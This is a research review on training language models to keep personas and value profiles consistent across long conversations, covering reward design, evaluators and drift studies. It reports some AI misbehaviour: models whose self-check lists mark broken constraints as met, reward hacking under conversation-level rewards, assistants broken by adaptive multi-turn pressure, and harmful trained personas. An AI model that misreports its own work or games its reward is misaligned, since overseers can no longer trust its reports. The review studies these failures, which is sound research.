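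Shea and Yu (2023), in *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the three-billion-parameter version of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. They matched human replies from PersonaChat with labels from a second dataset, in which people had marked whether two sentences agree, conflict or are unrelated. This gave about 42,000 replies, each with a persona and the preceding conversation. They assigned a reward of +1 to replies that expressed a persona fact and −1 to replies that contradicted one. Neutral replies scored 0, and they removed them.

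Each training step changes the model's weights in the direction

w × R × ∇ log π(r | s)

where r is the reply, s the persona and conversation so far, R the reward, and ∇ log π the change that would make the reply more likely. The importance weight w corrects for the fact that people wrote the replies, not the model. Ideally it is the reply's probability under the model divided by its probability among human writers, but nobody knows the human probability. Shea and Yu tried two substitutes.

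| Method | w for replies that fit the persona | w for contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GOLD | π(r \| s) | π(r \| s) |
| VaRMI | 1 | π(r \| s) |

GOLD, an existing method, treats all the human replies as equally probable. VaRMI, the paper's own method, assumes that the chatbot has already learned from human chats to give good replies about as often as people do, so it sets the ratio of the two probabilities to 1 for those replies. Fixing half of the weights at 1 also halved the weights' relative variation, which makes training steadier.

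GOLD and VaRMI did not differ significantly on an automatic test in which the chatbot ranked 31 possible replies for each of 542 conversations. It ranked a contradictory reply first in 30.6% of conversations before training, 19.9% after GOLD and 20.3% after VaRMI. It ranked a neutral reply first in 13.3% of conversations before training and about 5% after. The correct reply in this test always expresses a persona fact, so never choosing a neutral reply does not lower a model's score.

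Ninety people then chatted with the original chatbot or one of the trained versions, 30 with each, for at least seven turns. They saw the persona only afterwards, when they rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

| Model | Persona consistency | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| GOLD | 4.30 | 2.77 |
| VaRMI | 3.97 | 3.33 |

GOLD made the chatbot much more consistent but apparently worse to talk to. Several users said it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona, and some found the conversation almost scripted. In one chat, it played a Catholic nurse who loves pizza. When the user asked how often it went to confession, it answered, "Every time i eat pizza." The user said it didn't seem to understand confession, and it apologised and asked whether the user liked pizza.

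VaRMI did better on average but had the same fault. When one user asked the VaRMI chatbot to forget about ice cream and suggest a colour to wear to a party, the chatbot asked what colour the ice cream was. Even the original chatbot, when a user asked for the name of a park, replied that the park was a state park and that the chatbot loved to eat meat there.

In the raw ratings, only GOLD's gain in consistency was statistically significant. Its loss of 0.43 in quality has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could produce a gap that large about one time in seven. VaRMI's gains became significant only after a correction for how harsh or lenient each rater was, and that correction relies on little data when each person rates a single conversation. The users' comments are therefore an important part of the evidence that GOLD's gain in consistency came with a loss of quality.

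### Why GOLD was more rigid than VaRMI

Shea and Yu removed neutral replies from the data for both methods, so the removal alone can't explain the difference. Keeping those replies would have changed little anyway, because a reward of 0 makes the update 0. But the lack of neutral replies may explain what the two chatbots had in common. Every rewarded reply mentioned a persona fact, so neither chatbot was rewarded for an answer that left the persona out.

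The weights are a more likely cause of the difference. Suppose the model gives both a good reply and a contradictory one a probability of 0.1. GOLD then gives a weight of 0.1 both to encouraging the good reply and to discouraging the contradiction. VaRMI gives the good reply a weight of 1 and the contradiction 0.1, so the model still learns mostly by imitating people. Imitation preserves some responsiveness because the good replies came from real conversations. One of them, "you must be very fast. hunting is one of my favorite hobbies", answers a partner who has just joked about chasing cheetahs.

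The model's predictions on held-out replies fit this explanation. VaRMI made good human replies more likely and contradictions much less likely. GOLD made both less likely, though it reduced the likelihood of contradictions more. GOLD therefore moved the chatbot away from how people talk even when they are in character.

GOLD also gives more weight to replies to which the model already assigns a high probability. A stock reply with a probability of 0.1 gets ten times the weight of an unusual reply with a probability of 0.01, even if the unusual one answers the user's remark better. This could produce a chatbot that keeps returning to one topic, such as pizza, whatever the user is discussing. The effect may have been milder in practice, because real replies have far smaller probabilities than these and Shea and Yu set a minimum weight to keep training from stalling.

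VaRMI's learning rate was also twice GOLD's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Training both methods at both rates would separate the two effects. Until someone runs that comparison, the weighting is the best available explanation, but it isn't established.

### Adapting to the other speaker

A model can recite its persona without being rewarded for it. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was only prompted with one that had supervised fine-tuning on film dialogues, both playing characters with short biographies. Rare words from the biographies appeared in the prompted model's dialogue in 40.7% of cases, compared with 5.2% after fine-tuning and 5.8% in the original films.

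In one pair of dialogues, a petroleum engineer talks to a glider pilot. The engineer played by the prompted model praises camaraderie, a word from the pilot's biography, and mentions leading projects as a petroleum engineer. The engineer played by the fine-tuned model asks what happened and whether there was a crash, and offers to take a look. The pilot then says the engine is giving trouble. This second engineer never names the profession, but seems practical and ready to deal with a problem.

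Occhipinti and colleagues also tested whether speakers adapt to their partners. A judge model picked a speaker's biography out of three similar ones, with some or all information about the partner hidden. If a speaker's lines depend on the partner, hiding that information should make the speaker harder to identify. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, compared with 33% for random guessing.

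| What the judge saw of the partner | Film dialogue | Fine-tuned model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography and lines | 82.0% | 59.4% | 75.5% |
| Biography only | 80.5% | 59.4% | 75.1% |
| Lines only | 58.8% | 51.7% | 74.2% |
| Nothing | 57.7% | 51.5% | 73.5% |

Hiding the partner lowered the judge's score by 24 points on film dialogue, 8 on the fine-tuned model's dialogue and only 2 on the prompted model's. The prompted characters recited their biographies, so, as expected, they were easy to recognise whoever they were talking to.

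Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the models adapt to their partners, but the partner's biography could have helped the judge even if the models hadn't adapted. The judge could match Sally's biography to Harry's, whatever they say, because both characters come from the same film. The partner's lines are better evidence of responsiveness. They barely helped the judge, but they did help people. In 360 human assessments of film and fine-tuned dialogues, accuracy was 35% when everything about the partner was hidden and 47% when the partner's lines were visible.

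The judge recognised the fine-tuned model's characters in 70% of dialogues with familiar partners but only 50% with unlikely ones, such as Harry with Superman. An unfamiliar topic made almost no difference (56.1% against 56.6%). Part of the partner gap may again come from familiar partners having related biographies, but the gap is still a reason to vary partners in the training data at least as much as topics.

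Fine-tuning doesn't always stop a model from reciting its persona. In the case studies in *MoCoRP* (2025), one model fine-tuned on persona dialogues missed the context and repeatedly answered from its persona, and another echoed both the persona and the user's question. *MoCoRP* proposes training a model on how each persona sentence relates to the reply, and its examples show replies that fit both the persona and the context. These examples were selected, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

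### Conversation quality after reinforcement learning

Abdulhai and colleagues reported large average gains in consistency from PPO and also checked for side effects. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons and the original Llama won 22.9%, after an adjustment for length. PPO therefore did little harm to general instruction-following. But AlpacaEval 2 uses instructions to an assistant, so the result is almost no evidence of whether a simulated patient listens to the therapist.

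In a second, more relevant test, GPT-4o-mini rated the trained models' conversations on qualities from FED, a set of questions for evaluating chatbots. It used a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to percentages.

| Quality | Conversation partner | Student | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 96% | 90% | 50% |
| Persona quality | 92% | 80% | 65% |
| Understanding of the partner | 84% | 75% | 60% |
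| Relevance | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Adaptivity | 72% | 75% | 40% |
| Informativeness | 72% | 55% | 35% |

The patient scored lowest on all six measures, and its weakest scores were for informativeness and adaptivity. Training may have taught it to repeat symptoms. It may also have played the role convincingly, since a depressed person may be withdrawn, say little and resist suggestions, all of which would lower its scores on a scale made for chatbots. Realistic acting is a weaker explanation for the 50% coherence score, because a depressed person can still follow a conversation.

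Without ratings for the untrained model, these figures can't show what PPO changed. The sample is also tiny, at ten conversations per role, and may have been even smaller. Every score for the conversation partner is a multiple of 4, and every score for the other two roles is a multiple of 5. Averages of five-point ratings would follow that pattern with five conversations for the partner and four for each of the other roles, but not with ten. The gap in adaptivity between the patient and the other roles is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of 10 points means little.

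Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as static and "may in fact penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective". This is likely because their judge is given only one line at a time. If Marek says in his thirtieth reply that talking has helped a little, that line alone doesn't show whether he has slept better for a month or has simply given in to a kind remark.

They suggest that training on all three of their consistency measures together might make behaviour more robust. Such training could also make this problem worse, because Marek's change of mind would fail the line-to-line check too, even if he had good reasons for it.

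### Personas and explicit requests

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* tested what happens when a user assigns a role and also gives exact instructions. The researchers took requests from real chat logs, such as writing a clinical guideline as a cardiologist, and made a second version of each without the role. They added the same constraints to both, such as a word count, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models answered, and each conversation continued for three to five turns.

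Every model scored lower on following the constraints when it was given a role. The drop ranged from 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. A program checked the constraints, so errors by a judge model can't explain the drop. The drop was no smaller for larger models. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model lost 25 points and the largest lost 29.

Longer answers don't explain the drop either. The odds of meeting the constraints with a role were about an eighth of the odds without one, and adjusting for length barely changed that ratio. Most of the drop came from constraints on the text's content rather than its outer structure. What counts as a good answer for the role seems to conflict directly with the user's instructions about what to write.

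The role also increased expert depth by 18 to 20 points in the Qwen models, 11 in Gemini 3 Flash and 8 in GPT-5.4, though it hardly changed it in Claude or Llama. When one model was asked to plan a system for detecting sepsis "as a data scientist", its plan included a warning that the usual rapid infusion of fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury, while the plan written without the role was generic. A team that removed the role to protect instruction-following would lose such improvements.

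The study compared prompts, so it doesn't show what persona training does. Training that strengthens a persona could make a model follow instructions even less well. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with a persona at first followed instructions less well than models without one, then partly caught up as their personas faded. A model trained to keep its persona might never catch up. A team can check by giving the model requests with specific constraints before and after training, with the persona in the prompt both times. Running AlpacaEval without a persona wouldn't detect the problem.

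### When training for correct answers weakens the persona

Training can also push a model towards good answers and away from the persona. Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. The program doesn't score style, but Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) argue in *PerMix-RLVR* that RLVR still changes the model's style, because some styles lead to correct answers more often than others.

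They model a reply as a style s followed by reasoning in that style. After training with a penalty β for moving away from the original model, the probability of each style is

π*(s | c) ∝ π_ref(s | c) × [1 + (e^{1/β} − 1) μ(s, x)]

where c is the prompt, x the problem, π_ref the original model, and μ the chance that the original model solves the problem in that style. Suppose a model uses a formal style and a childlike style equally often, and solves a problem 80% of the time in the formal style and 20% in the childlike one. With β = 0.5, the terms in brackets are 6.1 and 2.3, so the formal style's share rises from 50% to 73%. The reward never mentioned style, but the childlike voice has lost almost half of its share.

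Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't separate style from reasoning this neatly. To address this, they put a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt for each training problem and leave the reward unchanged. This trains the model to solve problems in many voices. The penalty also compares the trained model with the original model under the same persona, which discourages it from dropping the voice.

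They trained Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics with and without these personas. The table shows scores from PersonaGym, a role-play test scored from 1 to 5, and accuracy on MATH500, a harder set of problems, under the persona that did worst.

| Training | Persona consistency | Speaking habits | Average of five role-play scores | MATH500, worst persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 2.44 | 2.76 | 28.6% |
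| RLVR | 3.06 | 2.13 | 2.79 | 34.0% |
| PerMix-RLVR | 3.41 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 41.0% |

Ordinary RLVR lowered persona consistency slightly, and mixing in personas more than reversed the loss. But the test used 16 personas and two judge models, and every role-play score is consistent with an average of 32 whole-number ratings. If so, the fall in persona consistency from 3.19 to 3.06 is only four rating points in total. The speaking-habits score fell more, by about ten points in total, which fits the theory better. The average of all five role-play scores didn't fall.

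Oh and colleagues also had two public models solve mathematics problems in the persona of a kindergartener. A judge found Llama 3.1 8B more childlike in 50% of pairs and Qwen3 32B, which had RLVR training, more childlike in 33%. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about RLVR.

The evidence that RLVR harms personas is suggestive, but the remedy takes little effort because it changes only the prompts. A team that trains a model on both personas and checkable tasks could adopt it as a precaution, then test whether the effect lasts in long conversations, which Oh and colleagues did not examine.

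One of their goals, that a model's accuracy should hardly depend on its persona, can conflict with playing the persona faithfully. The ratio of worst to best accuracy on MATH500 rose from 0.68 with RLVR to 0.82 with their method. A user who gives an assistant a cheerful voice will want its arithmetic to stay correct. But a simulated kindergartener who solves competition problems is out of character, and a teacher who practises with such a pupil doesn't learn how to help a child who is stuck.

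### Rewarding replies that answer

Training on data like Shea and Yu's could give neutral replies a positive reward, perhaps a third of the reward for expressing a persona fact. A reward of 0 wouldn't help, because it leaves the model unchanged. But "That's nice, thanks for sharing" is also neutral, so the reward should go only to neutral replies that respond to the content of the other speaker's last message.

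Extra credit for neutral replies would probably make little difference to a reward like that of Abdulhai and colleagues, since their judge already accepts most lines that don't contradict the persona. A separate reward for responsiveness is more promising. A judge would see the recent conversation and the new reply, but not the persona, and decide whether the reply makes sense as a response to the last message. The judge should be instructed to accept refusals, evasions and changes of subject that show the speaker has heard the question. Otherwise, Marek would lose points for being guarded.

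Using the lower of the persona and responsiveness scores would again prevent a model from making up for a missing answer by reciting its profile. Gul and colleagues found that rewards for several qualities can work together in UserLM-2.0, but those rewards covered a user's task rather than a personality.

A trainer can also measure responsiveness without a judge, by comparing how likely the reply is after the real message and after an unrelated one:

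A = log q(r | p, h, u) − log q(r | p, h, u′)

Here q is a fixed language model, r the reply, p the persona, h the earlier conversation, u the real last message and u′ a message from another conversation. Suppose u is the therapist's question to Nora about whether she ate today, and u′ is a question about where she grew up. "Toast, around four" might have a probability of 0.001 after u and 0.00001 after u′, so A is 4.6. "I'm a night-shift nurse" might have the same probability after both, so A is 0.

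Copying the partner's words would also raise A, so the measure needs a penalty for repetition. A justified silence or a deliberately evasive answer may score low. The measure therefore works better for finding replies a person should read, or for comparing two versions of a model, than as the only reward.

Training data can also make a model more responsive. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote the users' messages in existing conversations in the styles of different invented people. They then generated new assistant replies to fit each user and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results. The model adapted its style to real users more closely than one trained on the original conversations. When they rewrote the users' messages but kept the old replies, instruction-following got worse, perhaps because the replies no longer quite fitted the messages. A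 team that edits the users' messages when training a persona should therefore regenerate the persona's replies too.

### Stating what may change

A persona description can list what is fixed, what may change and what would justify the change. Marek's age, job and bereavement are fixed. His belief that talking is useless may gradually soften after the counsellor's advice has produced a result he can see, such as a week of better sleep. Praise and encouragement alone shouldn't change it.

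Without this list and the conversation so far, the judge will keep marking justified changes as errors. The condition should also depend on something the model can't easily make up. If Marek may change whenever he says he has slept better, the model can invent the good nights and have him recover by his third message. It would be safer for the pipeline to introduce the improvement, for instance by telling the model between sessions how Marek has slept.

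To separate steadiness from rigidity, a team can run each persona in two versions of the same conversation, one with a good reason to change and one with only friendly pressure. These invented results show why both are necessary:

| Model | Changes after a good reason | Changes after pressure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Too compliant | 95% | 85% |
| Rigid | 5% | 5% |
| Responsive | 70% | 10% |

A test that included only pressure would score the rigid model higher. Some people are stubborn, so not every persona should change in 100% of cases with a good reason, but the gap between the columns should be wide.

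The model needs a rule for whether a user's explicit request overrides the persona's style. Doan and colleagues wrote twelve styles for assistants and specified that a user's explicit instructions override the style. The Socratic tutor could have the same rule, with an exception if the school doesn't want it to give answers. The rule shouldn't apply to a simulated patient, because patients don't have to obey their therapists. The training data must also include requests that conflict with the persona's style, so that the model gets practice in applying the rule. Mixing personas into tasks with checkable constraints, as Oh and colleagues did with mathematics, might provide this practice, but their tests covered only mathematics, code and role-play.

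### Stopping before the model becomes rigid

The easiest remedy to add is to save versions of the model during training and choose an earlier one. Shea and Yu suggest that the best level of consistency may be closer to VaRMI's 3.97 than to GOLD's 4.30, particularly in a seven-turn chat, where few people would mention everything in their profile. But a trainer can't use consistency alone to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising as the model becomes more rigid.

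The team therefore needs to score each saved version for responsiveness and set a minimum score in advance, such as the supervised model's score minus a small margin. Suppose three successive versions score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.94 for consistency and 0.85, 0.84 and 0.60 for responsiveness. The second is the best choice, because the third gains 0.04 in consistency but loses 0.24 in responsiveness.

Stopping training early works only if the model becomes consistent before it becomes rigid. If responsiveness falls from the start, every saved version loses some responsiveness as it gains consistency, and the team has to change the reward or the data.

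## Training for values rather than character traits

Values are harder to check than character traits. If Marek says he drives a taxi, a judge can see that this contradicts his profile. A value profile might require a model to put honesty above comfort, but most of its replies will be neither dishonest nor unkind whichever it puts first, so a judge can't tell from them whether it is following the profile.

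### An example: honesty above comfort

Suppose a model plays a writing mentor with that profile. A user has spent six years on a novel and asks whether it is ready to send to agents. The mentor's instructions include an editor's note saying that the opening is slow and the ending is excellent.

| Reply | Honest | Comforting |
|---|---|---|
| "It's ready. Send it tomorrow." | No | Yes |
| "No. The first hundred pages drag." | Yes | No |
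| "Not yet. The opening is slow, but the ending is excellent." | Yes | Partly |

The first reply violates the profile. The second puts honesty first but offers no comfort, which the profile ranks lower but still includes. The third is the best. To score the replies, a judge needs both the profile and the editor's note, because the first reply would be honest if the novel were ready.

One value can support several replies, so rewarding similarity to a single model answer would penalise other good replies. The third reply also doesn't show which value the mentor puts first, since a mentor who prioritised comfort might have given it too. The ranking becomes clear only when the mentor can't fully satisfy both values. If the user says, "Please just tell me it's ready," then "It's ready" puts comfort first, while "I can't say that, but the notes can wait until tomorrow" follows the profile.

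Many conversations contain no such choice. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice in a sample from WildChat. Suppose a conversation of thirty replies contains three choices and the mentor gets all three wrong. A reward that accepts every reply without a contradiction would still give the conversation 27/30, or 0.9. Scoring only the three choices gives 0, but a reward based on three verdicts is noisy, so the pipeline should add more choices to each conversation.

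*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses requests that put two values in conflict, such as honesty and wellbeing, and keeps each request fixed while changing which value the system prompt puts first. A training set built this way would include the novelist's plea under both rankings, with a different preferred reply for each, so the model would have to use the profile to do well on both.

Judges may disagree about whether a text expresses a value. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), two models used a list of ten basic values to label the morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini found none in 4.8%. Both found values in nearly all the morals that a model had written, which suggests that models signal values more openly than people do. A poorly designed reward could strengthen this tendency and produce a mentor persona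 that keeps saying how honest it is. The judge prompt in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) reduces the incentive to name values, because the judge also counts values that a reply supports without naming.

The judge should see only the relevant values. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked six models which of two replies suited a user. With the user's full profile, including about 200 statements about values, the best models chose correctly less than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just those statements. When values and style favored different replies, the models tended to choose by style, so a judge might prefer a warm lie from the mentor to a reply that is truthful but curt.

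### Measuring how strongly a reply expresses a value

A profile also states how much each value matters, so a judge has to measure how strongly a text supports or opposes each one. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, tested the obvious method of having language models rate a text from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The ratings were unstable, and for 48% of the texts, the models disagreed even about whether the text supported or opposed the value.

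Their evaluator uses rankings instead. For each value, they collected about 10,000 short texts, had language models compare them in pairs, and fitted a score to each text. To score a new reply, a judge ranks it among five of these texts, chosen to cover the whole scale, from most supportive of the value to most opposed. It repeats this with two more sets of texts. The evaluator then finds the score for the reply that makes the three rankings most probable under the Plackett–Luce model:

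P(ranking) = Π_{j=1…k} exp(θ_j) / [exp(θ_j) + exp(θ_{j+1}) + … + exp(θ_k)]

Here k is the number of texts in the ranking, including the reply, and θ_j is the score of the text in place j. Each factor is the chance that the text in place j comes out ahead of all those below it.

Suppose the five texts have scores of −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 in each of three comparisons. If the judge puts the reply between the texts at 4 and 8 twice, and between those at 0 and 4 once, the reply's best-fitting score is about 4.6, before a final adjustment to the scale.

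Ranking cut the rate of disagreement about direction to 29%, which is still high. Agreement with human labels on which of two texts supports a value more strongly rose from 77% to 84%.

Kim and colleagues used the evaluator only to measure replies, but it could also supply a reward. If I is the reply's score and λ the strength that the profile asks for, a trainer could use

R = 1 − |I − λ| / 20

If the target score for honesty is 7, a reply that scores 4.6 earns a reward of 0.88 and one that scores 10 earns 0.85, so the mentor would lose reward by preaching.

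Scores for different values aren't comparable, because Kim and colleagues fit each value's scale separately. A 6 for honesty and a 5 for comfort doesn't mean that honesty came first, so the mentor would still need a judge that evaluates the choice itself. The method also takes many judge calls. Scoring thirty replies on two values takes 180 rankings, compared with 30 calls for prompt-to-line consistency. A team would also have to build a new collection of texts for any value outside the 32 that Kim and colleagues tested, as they did for Buddhist ethics.

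### A value set once, then 100 questions

Kim and colleagues used the evaluator to test whether a value lasts. At the start of a conversation, they told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B either to value benevolence strongly or to reject it strongly, and gave no reminder afterwards. The models then answered 100 questions from a value questionnaire in random order, and the researchers repeated the run 50 times for each condition.

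Both instructions gradually lost their effect, with scores moving towards neutral slightly faster when the instruction was to reject benevolence. The questions were in random order, so the decline can't come from later questions being less relevant to benevolence. But the test covered only one value, and it used a list of unrelated questions rather than a conversation in which a partner reacts and argues. Kim and colleagues also don't describe a run without an instruction, which would show whether the models were returning to their own default level of benevolence.

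### When the model and the user favour different values

A model's own default values matter a good deal. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied the trade-offs between self-direction (independence) and security, and between universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and power. Both trade-offs come from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a psychological theory that places conflicting values on opposite sides of a circle.

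The researchers wrote five scenarios for each trade-off. Gemma 4 31B played a user who pushed for one value, the other, or neither. Qwen3-14B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 played the assistant. The researchers steered the assistant with a system prompt, with a system prompt plus corrections when a judge detected drift, or by adding a direction to its activations at a fixed or adaptive strength. They ran each combination five times, with ten turns per conversation.

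To track the assistant's values, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that reads values from a model's activations:

s = Wh + b

where h is the activation at the last token, s a list of scores for ten values, and W and b the numbers that the probe learns from labelled texts. After standardising the scores, they computed

A_t = z_a − z_b

where z_a and z_b are the scores at turn t for the two sides of the trade-off. Given one text that expresses a value and one that doesn't, the probe scores the right one higher about 83% of the time. Liscio and colleagues trained it on separate texts and did not check it against human judgements of the conversations, so small movements in A_t mean little.

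Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When only the user pushed for a value, they tended to follow. When the assistant and user pushed in opposite directions, the average score favoured the model's own preferred value in 39 of 48 cases, whichever speaker was arguing for it. This count overstates how often steering failed, because the score already favoured that value before steering. An instruction could make a model favour power much more than before and still be counted as a failure.

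Early success often faded. In one condition, both Llama 8B and its user had instructions to favour power. With a system prompt, Llama moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and favoured universalism again by turn 7. In another condition, Qwen had an instruction to favour self-direction while the user pushed for security. Its score fell from 2.10 at the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Part of that fall was not due to steering, since Qwen's score also dropped in conversations without steering, though by less than half as much.

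Steering through activations faded less, but it could make the model incoherent. When the researchers steered Qwen towards security at a fixed strength and the user also pushed it that way, a judge's rating of its coherence fell from 83.5 to 25.0 out of 100 because Qwen repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The corrections did no better than the plain system prompt in the trade-off between self-direction and security. Leins and colleagues had more success with corrections for personas, but theirs gave specific advice about behaviour.

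These results suggest testing a training method on both a value ranking and its reverse. If the base model already prefers honesty to comfort, training may have contributed little to a mentor persona that stays honest for 200 turns. Training a second copy to put comfort first would show whether the method can work against the model's existing preference.

### Following rules over a long conversation

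Organisations often express their values as rules for an assistant, and rules are easier to check. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns, using rules about form and style extracted from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky." A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first and last turns.

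| When the user gave the rules | Average model | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random points | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure overstates the effect of length, because those conversations began with one rule and ended with three. If a model follows each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, it follows all three only 51% of the time. But adding rules gradually also lowered accuracy. When the user added a rule every five turns, all three were in force from turn 11. From then on, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had started with all three, even though two of the rules were more recent.

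When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its initial level and then fell again, often faster than before. The models could still follow new rules late in a conversation. Some models may have lost the oldest rules because the software dropped early messages once a conversation outgrew the context window. Dropped messages can't explain the last row of the table, where the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns.

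A value profile with several entries may have the same problem. But style rules are only a proxy for values here, because a model can follow "be snarky" in every reply, while honesty matters mainly when the model has a choice to make.

#### Reciting a rule and obeying it

As with personas, a model can know its rules and still break them. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models write research proposals under five to eight fixed constraints. Over six turns, the user asked for improvements, such as more novelty. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. The models restated them almost perfectly, and the few poor answers were mainly due to a limit on output length.

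The share of proposals that departed from a constraint despite a correct restatement ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as the judge. In most of these cases the model had stretched a constraint, and judges disagree about where stretching begins, so the human ratings are more informative. People found an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one step and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

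The models were also poor at checking their own work. The final proposals included a checklist of constraints. In 229 cases, a commercial model's checklist mentioned a constraint that the proposal had stretched or broken. The checklist marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and never marked it as broken. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) cites research with a similar lesson for values, which found that models' priorities shifted between multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers. The mentor could likewise say that honesty comes first and still call the novel ready.

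#### Pressure and length

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) examines 300 policies for assistants in 30 industries. The policies cover matters that ordinary safety training ignores. For example, a school might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. With the policy in the system prompt, six models broke the rules in 0.2% to 3.9% of cases when a user made a single forbidden request, and in 0.1% to 7.9% when two to four permitted requests came first.

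When another model adapted its requests to the assistant's answers for up to seven turns, the figures rose to between 25.1% and 84.4%. This measure is harsher because it counts a rule as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. If every rule were equally hard to break and the attempts were independent, the rates per attempt would be about 6% and 31%. The judge agreed only moderately with people (kappa 0.51, compared with 0.73 between two people). The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old.

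Without pressure, a few extra turns did little harm here, but *SEQUOR* found a large decline over 50 turns, also without pressure. A test of a value profile therefore needs both long conversations and a user who pressures the model to abandon its values.

### What carries over from persona training

Many of the methods used to train personas should also work for values. Abdulhai and colleagues used a persona judge for their reward, and a judge of values could replace it. For some values, a program could do the judging. For example, it could check whether a simulated thrifty shopper buys the cheaper product, a case similar to the simulated shoppers with dealbreakers described earlier.

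No published study seems to have trained a value profile into a model using rewards over whole conversations. The closest work trains on existing data. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) used answers to value surveys as the training signal and tested whether behaviour changed as well as survey answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1 8B for each of 19 values, using DPO on pairs of replies in which one expressed the value strongly and the other didn't.

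They then tested whether the model's advice reflected the priorities of 152 people who had filled in a questionnaire. For each request, a classifier gave every value a relevance r_v of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system computed

s_v = u_v × r_v

where u_v is the value's importance to the person, relative to that person's average. It used the two values with the highest results. In the table, the match is the rank correlation between a person's priorities and the values that a judge found in the reply.

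| Method | Match with the person's priorities | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Trained adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Trained adapters and two selected values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Training alone did no better than a well-chosen prompt, but combining them helped considerably. The loss in reasoning may be smaller than it looks, since people rated the combined method 3.88 and the untrained model 4.10. Human ratings give weaker evidence for the gain in values. People rated the selected values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale when the prompt named them, and they didn't rate the values in the trained model's replies. The model was worst at reflecting values such as power and achievement, which again suggests that values opposed to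 its defaults are the hardest to train.

All of these were single replies, so the study doesn't show whether trained values last through a long conversation. It is also unclear how well a model can hold several values at once. When Kim and colleagues prompted models with five values at different strengths, the value with the strongest positive target dominated, and instructions to reject a value mostly weakened it without reversing it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that adapters for conflicting values may partly cancel out.

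Training on whole conversations wouldn't prevent reward hacking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the reward for a conversation was the average score of the model's replies. The model learned to exploit the same weaknesses in the reward as it had when trained on single replies.

A direct experiment would train the mentor on conversations written to include choices between honesty and comfort, with one version taught to put honesty first and another to put comfort first. To test whether each ranking generalises across conversation length, researchers would then place new choices early and late in conversations and have some users plead for the dishonest answer. A good mentor should change its tone for a distressed user but keep its ranking.

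### When the profile is harmful

These methods would work just as well for a harmful profile. A developer could train a model to reject benevolence and keep rejecting it for a hundred turns. For research, Open Character Training has already put a persona that disguises harmful advice into the weights of three small models.

A harmful profile that exists only in a prompt may fade, as the rejection of benevolence did. Liscio and colleagues warn against relying on fading as a safeguard, because some steering methods kept their direction against opposing pressure. Training that made values persist would also stop a harmful profile from fading. Refusals give some protection, and Kim and colleagues found that models refused most often when the prompt told them to reject a value strongly. Claude 4 and gpt-oss refused relatively often, and Grok 4 seldom did. But these models were only prompted, and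 further training might weaken refusals too.

Even a harmless profile of a person's values can help someone manipulate them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect advice that matches a person's values to be more persuasive, whoever gives it and whatever their motive. They argue that no change to the method can remove this risk. They propose telling users when a system has tailored content to their values, and using a person's profile only with informed consent that the person can withdraw. Liscio and colleagues also ask developers to disclose value steering. Kim and colleagues limit their database to non-commercial research and prohibit its use for surveillance or political manipulation.

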